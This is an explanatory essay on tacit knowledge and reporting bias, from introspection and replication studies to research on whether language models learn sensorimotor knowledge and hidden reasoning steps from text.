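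In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. That pair was meant to make them think of Tide, an American brand. Across eight such tests, memorising the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could still remember the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

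Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who answer such questions report whatever seems plausible under their theory of what influences people, rather than looking inward. One sign of this is that outsiders give the same answers. Students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, either with or without a description of a messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had increased the emotional impact, and those who read the scene without it predicted that it would have. But the two groups found the scene equally moving.

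Most writers share the theory, so, as with the cyclists' manuals, more text of the same kind won't correct the error.

People can misreport their own past opinions too. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study by Goethals and Reckman, who asked high school students what they thought about busing children for racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed it in groups with a persuasive classmate who was secretly working for the researchers. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. They then had to recall their original opinion, knowing that the researchers had it on file, and on average they remembered having been against busing all along. A student who didn't remember changing their mind would not report the change in a later essay on busing.

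Ericsson and Simon replied that people go wrong in such studies because the questions are about things they never attended to, so they have to guess. They argued that people report their thoughts reliably if they say them aloud during the task or recall them immediately afterwards, as long as nobody asks them to explain them.

The two sides interpret one experiment differently. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they got stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it as it came back, typically within 45 seconds of the hint. Fewer than a third of them said that the hint had helped. Nisbett and Wilson add that some people had also seen a useless hint, and that all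 of them credited that one instead.

Ericsson and Simon instead point out that everyone in Maier's study who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. Those who did not mention it said the solution had come to them all at once. On this reading, people accurately reported whatever steps they had noticed, and some had noticed none. This fits the rest of Ericsson and Simon's account well, though it doesn't explain why people credited the useless hint.

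Famous stories of sudden insight may also leave out the steps that led to it. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, and that nothing in his earlier thoughts had prepared him for it. Ericsson and Simon note that creative people often write such accounts years later. In 1937, Durkin had people think aloud while they solved block puzzles. Some of them reported flashes of insight, but the recordings always contained the steps that had led up to them.

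*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) goes further, arguing that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that their subjects may have been responding to cues about what the experimenter expected. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They had also deliberately chosen situations in which they thought people would be wrong.

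The dispute doesn't undermine the finding that people often misreport their reasons when they explain themselves afterwards. Most writing about thinking is done afterwards, and hardly anyone publishes a running commentary on their own thoughts. Even a running commentary would be incomplete. The colonoscopy surgeons failed to explain at least half of the steps while thinking aloud, as Ericsson and Simon would expect of steps that practice had automated.

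### 193 experiments

Even scientific papers, which include a methods section so that other people can repeat the work, can leave out necessary details. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a large project that tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential cancer papers published between 2010 and 2012. Its organisers could not design a complete protocol for any of the experiments from the original paper alone.

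Most of the details that papers left out at this stage were mundane, such as the catalogue numbers of materials, how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse, and on which day they had taken their measurements. As with the steps that mathematicians skip in a solution, somebody knew these details and could have written them down in a line or two. Errington and colleagues suspect that word limits and a lack of interest in methods were partly to blame. When they contacted the original researchers, they got extremely helpful replies about 26% of the experiments, and no help or no reply about 32%. One researcher answered a request for details with "a standard procedure was used". That could be carelessness, or the procedure could have become so automatic that the researcher no longer noticed its steps.

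Tacit skill is a more likely explanation for the later problems. Before laboratory work began, the project asked the original researchers for comments, and independent experts reviewed every protocol. Even so, 51 of the 76 experiments that the laboratories started (67%) needed changes to the protocol. Some changes were small, such as a different concentration of antibody, but others were more serious. In one experiment, researchers gave mice cancer cells that should have glowed after the injection of a chemical, allowing the team to track the disease. The mice developed the disease but did not glow. The team had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study to find new timings before the experiment worked. Another protocol required at least 80% of a batch of cancer cells to switch on an added gene. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original researchers' suggestions, but eventually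 gave up.

The original laboratories may have had a skill they couldn't describe, or they may have reported effects that didn't exist. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, analysed the experiments that the project completed. Of 112 effects that they could judge by five criteria, only 46% met at least three. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect, the median effect in the repeat was 85% smaller. If an effect never existed, no special skill was needed to produce it, and a failure to repeat it is not evidence of tacit knowledge. So the 67% reflects missing skill, faulty original results and ordinary biological variation in unknown proportions.

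The project completed 50 of 193 experiments, but this number is even harder to interpret because many of the others were dropped over cost, delays or unavailable materials. An average attempt took almost four years. The finding that none of the papers gave enough detail to repeat the experiments is more reliable, because it holds whether or not the original results were right.

### Copying a laser

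In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new type of carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how other physicists learned to build one. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reports that seven British laboratories had built or were building TEA lasers by the summer of 1971. The equipment was fairly cheap, much had been published on the subject, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it.

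Scientists withheld some of the missing information on purpose. One at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "always enough to show that you've done it", but never enough to let anyone else do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which worked well because the visitors didn't know what to ask.

Laser builders who wanted to help others still couldn't pass on details they didn't know were important. The success of one laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which physicists at the time considered insignificant, and only an experienced visitor noticed this. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found the electrodes impossible to make. A second filed them roughly to shape, a third used lengths of aluminium banister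 rail, and both groups' lasers worked perfectly.

Collins twice heard about failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. A language model that has read every paper about a device is in much the same position.

Collins warned that the case was untypical because the field was so new that few physicists had learned the relevant skills in training. He also could not rule out that someone might succeed using publications alone. A later article did include scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but one American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors.

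### Pork fat and patience

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, tried to separate the reasons why such knowledge is not written down. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time once set vibrating. They had measured values of the quality factor, or Q, which indicates how long the ringing lasts, as high as 400 million. Until 1999, nobody in the West had measured a Q above about 50 million. A group in Glasgow then passed 100 million, after spending a week in Moscow and hosting one of the Russian physicists twice, for a week each time.

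Some of what the visitor taught the Glasgow group could easily have gone into a paper. The group had been pumping air out of the apparatus for two and a half hours before each run. The visitor took half as long and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement, so he could fit in many more attempts. Neither side had realised that this was worth mentioning. Collins distinguishes cases like this from information left out because of secrecy or lack of space, and from things that people can demonstrate but not describe.

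The grease belongs partly in the last group. The crystal hung from a thread, and the Russian physicists did mention in a book that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the two touched. But there are no words for the right amount. A Glasgow physicist told Collins that he judged it by the band of grease the thread left on the crystal. The Russian visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him and found, by trial and error, that only some people had the right kind of skin.

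According to the Glasgow group's leader, the group mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value once several runs agreed on it, whereas the Russian spent days making tiny adjustments before he believed one. Collins proposed that scientists report how hard an experiment was, and gave an imaginary example in which the first success took 17 months and around 165 runs. This would add only a few sentences to a paper. He thought scientists left such details out because they would look like weakness under the current conventions of scientific writing. A reader who assumes from the usual style that an experiment was easy will give up too early.

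Trying to replicate a result can get some of this knowledge written down. *Replication after Collins*, an ethnography of psychologists who repeat experiments, describes how the attempt makes them reflect on the role of skill and experience. The cancer project also put its detailed protocols online, including the changes its laboratories had to make. But few experiments are ever repeated this way.

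### Blinking and murder

Most people who write are not trying to explain something completely, so their text is especially prone to reporting bias. In 2013 the computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme illustrated this with word counts from a large collection of web text. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times, about seven times as often as "blinked", which appeared about 390,000 times. These counts are a poor guide to behaviour, since people blink far more often than they commit murder.

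An adult blinks perhaps 15 times a minute while awake, so eight billion people blink about 10¹⁴ times a day. Murderers kill a little over a thousand people a day. That makes roughly a hundred billion blinks for every murder, and the word counts understate blinking, relative to murder, by a factor of several hundred billion.

The number of times an event is mentioned in text equals the number of times it happens multiplied by the average number of mentions per occurrence. Neither factor can be determined from the number of mentions alone. If people blinked half as often but wrote about each blink twice as often, the number of mentions would be the same.

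But readers can learn from more than how often text mentions something. A physiology textbook may state how often people blink, and a reader who finds that sentence can ignore the millions of others. The facts most likely to be missing are those so obvious that nobody has stated them, even in a textbook.

Science has its own reporting bias because researchers and journals prefer experiments that worked. Errington and colleagues cite a comparison between ordinary articles and Registered Reports, a format in which a journal commits to publishing a study before anyone knows the result. In the Registered Reports, 56% of the main results were negative, compared with 4% in the ordinary articles. If both groups of researchers were testing equally promising ideas, the ordinary articles should have contained 56 negative results for every 44 positive ones, but they contained only about two. The other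 54 would have gone unpublished or been turned into positive results before publication. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for their riskier ideas, which would account for some of the difference. Even so, someone who learned about research only from ordinary articles would have very little idea how often a promising experiment fails.

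## How much models learn about the senses and the body from text

People constantly mention in passing what their senses and muscles are doing, though they seldom set out to describe it. A reader who had never smelled anything could infer from novels that roses have a smell and justice doesn't. To measure how much of this information language models pick up, psychologists give them word questionnaires that thousands of people have already answered.

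### Rating 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models with two sets of human ratings. For one set, 829 people at the University of Glasgow rated words on qualities such as how pleasant or exciting they are. For the other, the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, 3,500 people rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience a thing through each of six senses and through actions with each of five body parts. The sixth sense is interoception, which covers feelings inside the body such as hunger. "Flower", for example, gets one number for smell and another for actions with the torso. When the researchers put the Lancaster questions to a model, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked instead how strongly people experience each thing.

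For each quality, the researchers measured how closely a model's ordering of the words matched people's, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. People don't fully agree with each other, so the researchers used the match between one person and another as a benchmark. In 16 of 28 comparisons on qualities such as pleasantness, they found no evidence that a model matched people less well than people match each other. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on parts of the body, and all six involved GPT-4.

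The preprint of this study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), covers only the two OpenAI models and the 4,442 words that appear in both sets. For emotion, salience and mental imagery, the median correlation with people was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. For the senses and movement, it was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4.

In the published study, the models did worst on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. The gap may also arise because human ratings of movement are less reliable. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) collected ratings of 112 ambiguous words in sentences, so that people knew whether "table" meant a wooden table or a table of data. They correlated each person's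 ratings with the average of everyone else's. The typical correlation was 0.64 for the senses but about 0.47 for actions. GPT-4's correlations with the human averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.75 and were also lower for actions. Even a model that had learned everything about movement would therefore show some of the gap. Unreliable ratings are unlikely to explain all of it, because Xu's benchmark already allows for disagreement between people, and the models still did worst on movement.

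### Did pictures help?

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on questions about sight. The correlation between the model's answers and people's rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for vision, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easily people can imagine a thing. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on text alone and GPT-4 on both text and images, so the images are the likely cause.

Xu and colleagues reasoned that if pictures caused the improvement, it should be largest for the qualities that correlate most strongly with vision in human ratings. In those ratings, vision has a correlation of 0.69 with ease of imagining and 0.01 with taste. Across all 18 qualities, the strength of the correlation with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. It accounted for 26% of the variation in how much Google's image-trained Gemini improved on its text-only PaLM.

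This does not show that pictures were the cause. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI did not disclose, and a larger model trained on more text might have improved in the same areas. GPT-3.5 already scored 0.90 on pleasantness, which left little room for improvement. The researchers called the analysis a pilot.

Other results make pictures look less important. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They took this as further evidence that models struggle with the senses, but it also shows that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared two text-only Qwen3 models with versions of the same size that accept images. The text-only versions did better on a similar rating task, by 0.70 to 0.52 for the larger pair and 0.51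 to 0.46 for the smaller. The versions may also differ in other parts of their training, so this doesn't show that pictures do harm.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images, to rate words one at a time. Its ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's ratings. A model that can describe a photograph surely has some idea which things are visible, so its score must depend on something besides what it knows.

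### What word statistics contain

One way to separate the two is to test whether the text contains the information at all. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, did this without a large language model, which might have been trained on pictures or published ratings. They collected ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers. For each word they also took an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises which other words tend to appear near it in web pages and news. To predict a word's rating, they multiplied each number by a weight and added up the results. They chose the weights using nine-tenths of the words and predicted the ratings of the rest.

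The formula's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. For "breakfast", people rated taste at 4.5 out of 5, and the formula predicted 3.0. For "longing", they rated feelings inside the body at 4.15, and the formula predicted 3.6.

Chen's own ratings also correlated at 0.62 with those of an earlier Chinese study that used the same 11 scales. Word statistics therefore predicted the ratings about as well as a different group of people did, although the earlier study covered only 664 nouns. The correlation for taste is low partly because more than 80% of the words scored below 1 for taste, so much of it depends on how people happened to order words that have no taste.

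In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu's study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language and whether the two can be separated. For vision, at least, the Chinese results suggest that a lot of it is embedded. The pattern came from text, but the formula relied on human ratings of more than 2,000 words to identify which combination of numbers stood for taste and which for touch.

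Wu and colleagues similarly trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. They calculated how far apart each pair of words was in people's ratings and in the model's, then correlated the two sets of distances. Training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58 on the English test. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's match with people's ratings of movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

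The model had not seen ratings for any of the test words, so it must have relied largely on what it learned in pretraining. The extra training probably taught it which knowledge the questions called for and how people use the scale. I would not call this acquiring a sense of the body. In the same study, training the model on multiple-choice questions about the senses barely improved its ratings, which supports this reading. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because there were only 800 questions, compared with about 26,000 examples in the English rating data.

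### Hug, friends, joy, sun

To see what models bring up when they aren't asked to rate a particular quality, Chlapanis and colleagues gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four associations, situations or properties for each, as spontaneously as possible. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example answer for "sympathy". The researchers then had another model sort the answers into four types: things people sense or do ("hug"), social associations ("friends"), internal states ("joy") and merely verbal associations ("sun").

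In an earlier study with the German originals of these nouns, 32.5% of people's answers were internal states and 26% were verbal associations. The corresponding shares were 13.5% and 44.7% for GPT-5.4, and 7.6% and 47.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The main score measures whether the model gives many answers of a given type for the same nouns as people do. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a correlation of 0.375. The researchers estimate that two panels of people would reach about 0.97, though that figure compares panel averages, and two individuals would agree much less. Larger models did no better than small ones. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters came last at 0.20, behind the version with 4 billion.

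The same 21 models did far better at rating than at listing. For 751 nouns, they rated their agreement with 14 statements, such as "I relate this word with human emotion", on a scale from 1 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.76, the closest to the human level of about 0.87. Qwen3 8B, which was trained only on text, scored 0.81 on the sensory statements. Scores for movement were still low, at 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, the models averaged 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing.

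Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these aspects of meaning when a question names them, but don't draw on them as people do when answering freely. Similarly, the surgeons supplied missing steps once an interviewer prompted them. This would weaken a model's answers to requests that don't mention the relevant sense or feeling. It might correctly rate how tiring it is to stand, yet plan an outdoor ceremony for elderly guests without chairs. Such a gap should be easier to close than a lack of knowledge, because a developer only has to get the model to use information it already has.

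Reporting bias seems to work similarly. A current chatbot will give a sensible number when asked how often people blink, though it will hardly ever mention blinking in the stories it writes. In 2020, the computer scientists Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi found that the models of the time partly overcame the bias. The models' estimates of how often common but rarely mentioned actions occur were more realistic than estimates based on word counts, but the models exaggerated very rare events even more than the text had.

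### Asking a model to see

A prompt can sometimes bring out this unused knowledge. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only Qwen3 models the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia images and had them continue each caption, with or without an instruction to imagine seeing the scene. From the models' internal activity as they wrote, the researchers worked out which ten other captions each caption most resembled. They did the same for the images, using a vision model trained only on pictures. Each caption's score was the fraction of its ten closest captions whose images were also among the ten closest to its own image.

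The instruction to see raised the score, and an instruction to hear did the same with sound recordings and an audio model. For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish, the neighbours without the instruction to see included a species of skink and a Korean–Chinese cultural centre. With the instruction, the model wrote about omelette, sauce and shrimp, and the neighbours were other plates of food.

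Adding random visual words to the captions lowered the score, so the details had to suit the scene. The instruction also worked only if the model then wrote something, which suggests that it had to spell out the visual details before they affected its later activity. The practical benefit was small. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about pictures that the model knew only from captions rose from 64.8% to 67.1%.

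### Cognition or style

The difference in the word lists could be stylistic. Developers train chatbots to give tidy, informative answers, so a chatbot might list "law" and "fairness" for "justice" because they look like a proper answer. Chlapanis and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. When they asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed. When they asked models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing, the answers of all three models tested became less like people's. When they asked for twelve answers instead of four, the models still gave at most about half as many internal states as people do.

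They also tested two models before chat training. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 4B scored 0.41 before this training and 0.37 after it, and Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 and 0.36. Chat training therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

The human comparison also has weaknesses. People read the nouns in German while the models received them in English, and different coders sorted the two sets of answers. Sorting also requires judgement, and when two of the researchers sorted the same answers by hand, they agreed on 69%. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and a second experiment based on an English-language study gave almost the same result.

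That second experiment included concrete nouns, and the results for these are the best evidence that the lists measure something other than knowledge. The best model scored 0.53 on them, against 0.92 for people. That is low, though Chlapanis and colleagues treat concrete nouns as the easy case, on which models do well. Current models can state that dogs bark and have fur, but they differ from people in which facts they mention first.

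The lists probably measure what a person or model selects to mention, which involves more than style but falls short of understanding. Psychologists can argue that the first things a person thinks of reveal what makes up the concept. But for a model trained to continue text, the selection may mainly reflect which words writers tend to put together.

### People born blind

People blind from birth provide a natural experiment in learning about appearance from language. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University had blind and sighted adults compare animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed, except about colour.

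This is surprising, because colour was the easiest of these features for sighted people to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Bedny's group concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is black.

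In a later study, the same researchers found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and gave similar reasons. Blind people had learned from language why things have the colours they do more reliably than they had learned the colours themselves.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a language model to a person born blind, since both have to learn how things look from words. The comparison is useful but imperfect. By the age of 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, thousands of times fewer than a large model reads. A model should therefore be better than a blind person at arbitrary facts it can memorise, such as the colour of a banana. But blind people can pick up a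 cat, feel its fur and hear it purr. Their success shows that a mind can do without sight, but a text-only model also lacks touch, hearing and movement.

### A child's eyes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that text is too small a source. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In 2024, he calculated that the child has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes in that time, assuming that two million optic nerve fibres carry ten bytes per second each. That was about fifty times the 2 × 10^13 bytes of text used to train the largest models of the time.

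Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that raw sensory data is highly redundant. A child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in more than a billion bytes by LeCun's figures, but learns almost nothing after the first second.

Measurements of the eye give a smaller total. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas, that a human retina sends the brain about 10^7 bits per second. Two eyes would then deliver about 1.4 × 10^14 bytes in four years, or seven times as much as the text, though training sets have grown since. They also cite an estimate that all human behaviour expresses about 10 bits per second. Over the same 16,000 hours this comes to 72 million bytes, far less than the text. The child's advantage can therefore be enormous or nonexistent, depending on whether one measures information as it enters through the senses or as it is expressed in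 behaviour.

Comparing blind and sighted children is a better test of whether learning depends on the number of bits received than any of these totals. In an older table that Xie and Alanwar reproduce, vision supplies about nine-tenths of all sensory information. Gwern has the stronger case on this point, because children born blind would know far less about the world than other children if learning depended on the number of bits, and they don't.

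But redundant data can still make something learnable, as the written steps did in the parity problem. A child who watches a thousand cups fall may learn little that isn't in a physics book, but learn it much more easily. LeCun's argument is also stronger for things that people rarely write down, such as how a full cup feels just before it spills.

### Rating the word "kick"

None of the rating studies can show whether a rater has experienced what a word describes. A model that rates "kick" perfectly gives a high number for the leg and a low one for taste, but someone paralysed from birth could give the same numbers.

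The questionnaire also collects very little information. With whole-number answers from 0 to 5, eleven ratings for each of the roughly 40,000 words in the Lancaster set would fit into about 140 kilobytes, less than a single photograph usually takes up. The ratings for "kick" don't specify how far to swing the leg back, when to shift the weight onto the other foot, or what to change if the ball is wet. How accurately a model rates "kick" therefore doesn't show how well it would control a leg. Testing that requires a body, such as a robot's.

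## Whether models can recover the unwritten steps of reasoning

A skipped step in an argument should be easier to restore than the feel of a kick, because the writer could have put it into words. As the parity problem showed, adding such steps to a text can make an otherwise unlearnable task easy. But having people go back and write out their reasoning would be slow, and many authors are dead or have forgotten it. Several research groups have instead had language models guess the missing reasoning and then trained other models on the guesses.

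### 480 million tokens of mathematics

Ruan and colleagues described web text as the compressed outcome of a longer thought process, and tried to recover that process from mathematical web pages. They cut each page into chunks of about eight sentences. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini each chunk along with the three before it, and asked for the thought that led from the earlier text to the new chunk, including the background knowledge the writer took for granted and the reasoning behind each claim. For example, one page covered principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. It included an instruction to centre the data on zero first, but little explanation of why. GPT-4o-mini added that without centring, the calculation would partly measure where the data lie instead of how they spread out.

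The researchers then continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by ordinary next-word prediction. For each chunk, they chose at random whether to put the thought before or after the text. Putting the thought first trained the model to generate a thought and then the text that followed from it, while putting the text first trained it to infer what the writer might have been thinking.

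Each version of the model trained on 8 billion tokens in total, but on different material. The table gives their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| New pages throughout | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with step-by-step reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
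| Thoughts mixed with unrelated pages | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Pages with their own thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The model trained on new pages throughout received about 17 times as much human text as the model trained on pages with thoughts, but did much worse.

GPT-4o-mini is far stronger than TinyLlama, so the thoughts it wrote may have taught TinyLlama mathematics that the pages neither stated nor implied. The paraphrases partly control for this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. They account for about 70% of the improvement on MATH over repeated pages.

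The mixture with unrelated pages still produced 85% of the improvement on MATH and about half of the improvement on GSM8K. This is harder to reconcile with the idea of recovering a writer's thoughts, because the thoughts in this mixture had nothing to do with the pages. The mixture also lacked the markers that set thoughts apart from ordinary text, so the remaining difference may not all come from matching thoughts to pages. Much of the benefit seems to come from reading mathematics with the steps written out, even when they aren't the writer's own steps.

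### Four guesses at each thought

To find out whether a model could do without a stronger one, Ruan and colleagues had TinyLlama write the thoughts itself. It first trained on a small set of pages with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, to learn what a thought looks like. Then, for each chunk of a larger collection, it wrote four candidate thoughts, and the researchers gave each one a weight:

w = p(z) p(x | z) / q(z | x)

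x is the chunk and z is the thought. p(z) is how probable the thought is in advance, and p(x | z) is how probable the thought makes the text. The new term, q(z | x), is the probability that the model writes this thought after seeing the text. Dividing by q(z | x) keeps the most obvious thoughts from being favored just because the model proposes them most often.

Suppose two candidates each have a prior probability of 0.001. The first makes the text 20% probable, and the model proposes it 50% of the time, so its weight is 0.0004. The second makes the text 30% probable, and the model proposes it 10% of the time, so its weight is 0.003. The procedure picks a candidate at random in proportion to its weight, so it would choose the second 88% of the time.

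The researchers trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the chosen thoughts, used that copy to write new thoughts for the same pages, and repeated the cycle. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and then levelled off. With some extra training on MATH-style problems, they also rose in the fourth round. Models trained this way outperformed models given the same amount of training on the raw pages. Writing more candidate thoughts for each chunk helped, and later rounds sometimes corrected mistakes in earlier thoughts.

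This only partly answers the objection about the stronger model, because GPT-4o-mini still supplied the first examples, though nothing new after that. The later improvement probably came from using the human text to decide which thoughts were worth keeping, and from the extra computation used for guessing. However, when the model answered from a few examples, its GSM8K scores fell over the rounds, although they stayed above those of models trained on raw pages. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematics had damaged the model's grasp of ordinary language.

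### "Immediate from the definitions"

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, tried harder to imitate an author at work, including hesitation and double-checking. One of their texts is an algebra lemma about three fields, which are number systems where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The field F lies inside E, which lies inside K. A number is algebraic over a field if it is a root of a polynomial whose coefficients belong to that field and are not all zero. For instance, √2 is algebraic over the fractions because it is a root of x² − 2. The lemma is that anything in K that is algebraic over F is also algebraic over E, and that if all of K is algebraic over F, then all of K is algebraic over E. The whole proof is "This is immediate from the definitions."

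The reconstructed thought starts with "Hmm, what does it say again?" and a reminder of what "algebraic" means. Next comes a polynomial with coefficients in F, and the conclusion that the number is algebraic over E because K contains F. That reason is wrong, since what matters is that E contains F. The second half returns to whether the conclusion follows and gives the right reason, that the same polynomial works over E. The thought ends with the conclusion that the proof is trivial and that it is enough to say so.

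This is useful as teaching material because it supplies the definitions and, on the second attempt, the missing step. But it is hard to believe that it records what the author thought. Someone writing an algebra textbook doesn't need to remind themselves what "algebraic" means, and may have thought nothing between stating the lemma and calling it immediate.

Another of their texts comes from a court decision that withholds companies' prices from publication. In the reconstruction, the judge searches for a justification and finds the harm to competition with an "Aha!" But according to the decision, all three parties had agreed on what to withhold, so the judge may not have had to search for an argument.

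Ishibashi and colleagues used the chat version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to generate such thoughts for 150,000 scientific texts and 150,000 extracts from legal cases. The base version of the model scored 65.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Further training on the scientific texts alone raised this to 67.3%, and training on the texts with thoughts raised it to 69.1%. On the science questions that another model had rated hardest, the base model scored 41.3% and the model trained with thoughts scored 51.8%.

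Training on legal texts with thoughts also raised the score on science and mathematics, from 64.0% to 68.3%, compared with 66.2% for the legal texts alone. Court decisions contain little science, so the model probably learned something general about working through a question. The chat version that wrote the thoughts is the same size as the base model, so it had no greater capacity, but Google had trained it further, and some of that training may have passed to the base model through the thoughts. The test prompts also contained worked thoughts in the same format, which may have favoured models that had seen it before.

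### Deleting steps and putting them back

Worked solutions show more of the reasoning than proofs do, but they also skip steps. In its first experiment, *Mind the Gap* (2025) deleted increasing numbers of steps from a large set of solved mathematics problems and trained models on what was left. Severe deletions cut accuracy by up to 27.83% and made the models learn more slowly.

The researchers removed one to three steps from complete solutions and trained a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters to find the gaps and fill them. They left one solution in five intact so that the model would also learn to leave complete arguments alone. They then used it to repair two published collections of solutions and trained other models on the repaired versions.

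Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, showed the largest improvement. It averaged 43.9% over six tests after training on the original version of the NuminaMath collection and 49.7% after training on the repaired version. Repairing the other collection added only 1.4 points.

Extra steps helped much less when they were in the wrong places. With a smaller model, filling the gaps in NuminaMath raised the average by 3.4 points, while inserting steps at random positions raised it by 0.6. A general model with 72 billion parameters, given instructions for finding gaps but no training, did nearly as well as the specialist on NuminaMath, but its repairs to the other collection lowered Llama's average by 2 points.

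Deleting steps therefore hurt much more than restoring them helped. We would expect this if people who write solutions for learners already include most of the steps that matter. The repair model also learned from steps removed more or less arbitrarily, whereas experts leave out the steps they find obvious, so it may be worse at detecting the gaps experts leave. Those gaps are probably more common in research papers than in worked solutions.

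### A reader's thoughts

A model can also learn from reasoning that isn't meant to reproduce the author's. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked an open model to simulate an expert studying a document, then appended the analysis to the document. Their example of something hard to learn directly is the number 890 in a solution that involves polynomial division, the remainder theorem and divisors. A well-known competition problem with that answer asks for the largest whole number n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. Setting n = −10 gives a remainder of −1,000 + 100 = −900, so n + 10 must divide 900. The largest divisor of 900 is 900 itself, so n + 10 = 900 and n = 890. A model that sees only the problem and the answer could memorise 890 without being able to solve the problem for other numbers.

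Wang and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each. One model's training text included the analyses, which took up so many of its tokens that it was trained on only about a third as many documents as the other. It still scored 50.1% on GSM8K, compared with the other's 19.2%, and 21.8% on MATH, compared with 9.1%. Its average over five tests was 43.9%, close to the 46.8% of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on 150 times as many tokens.

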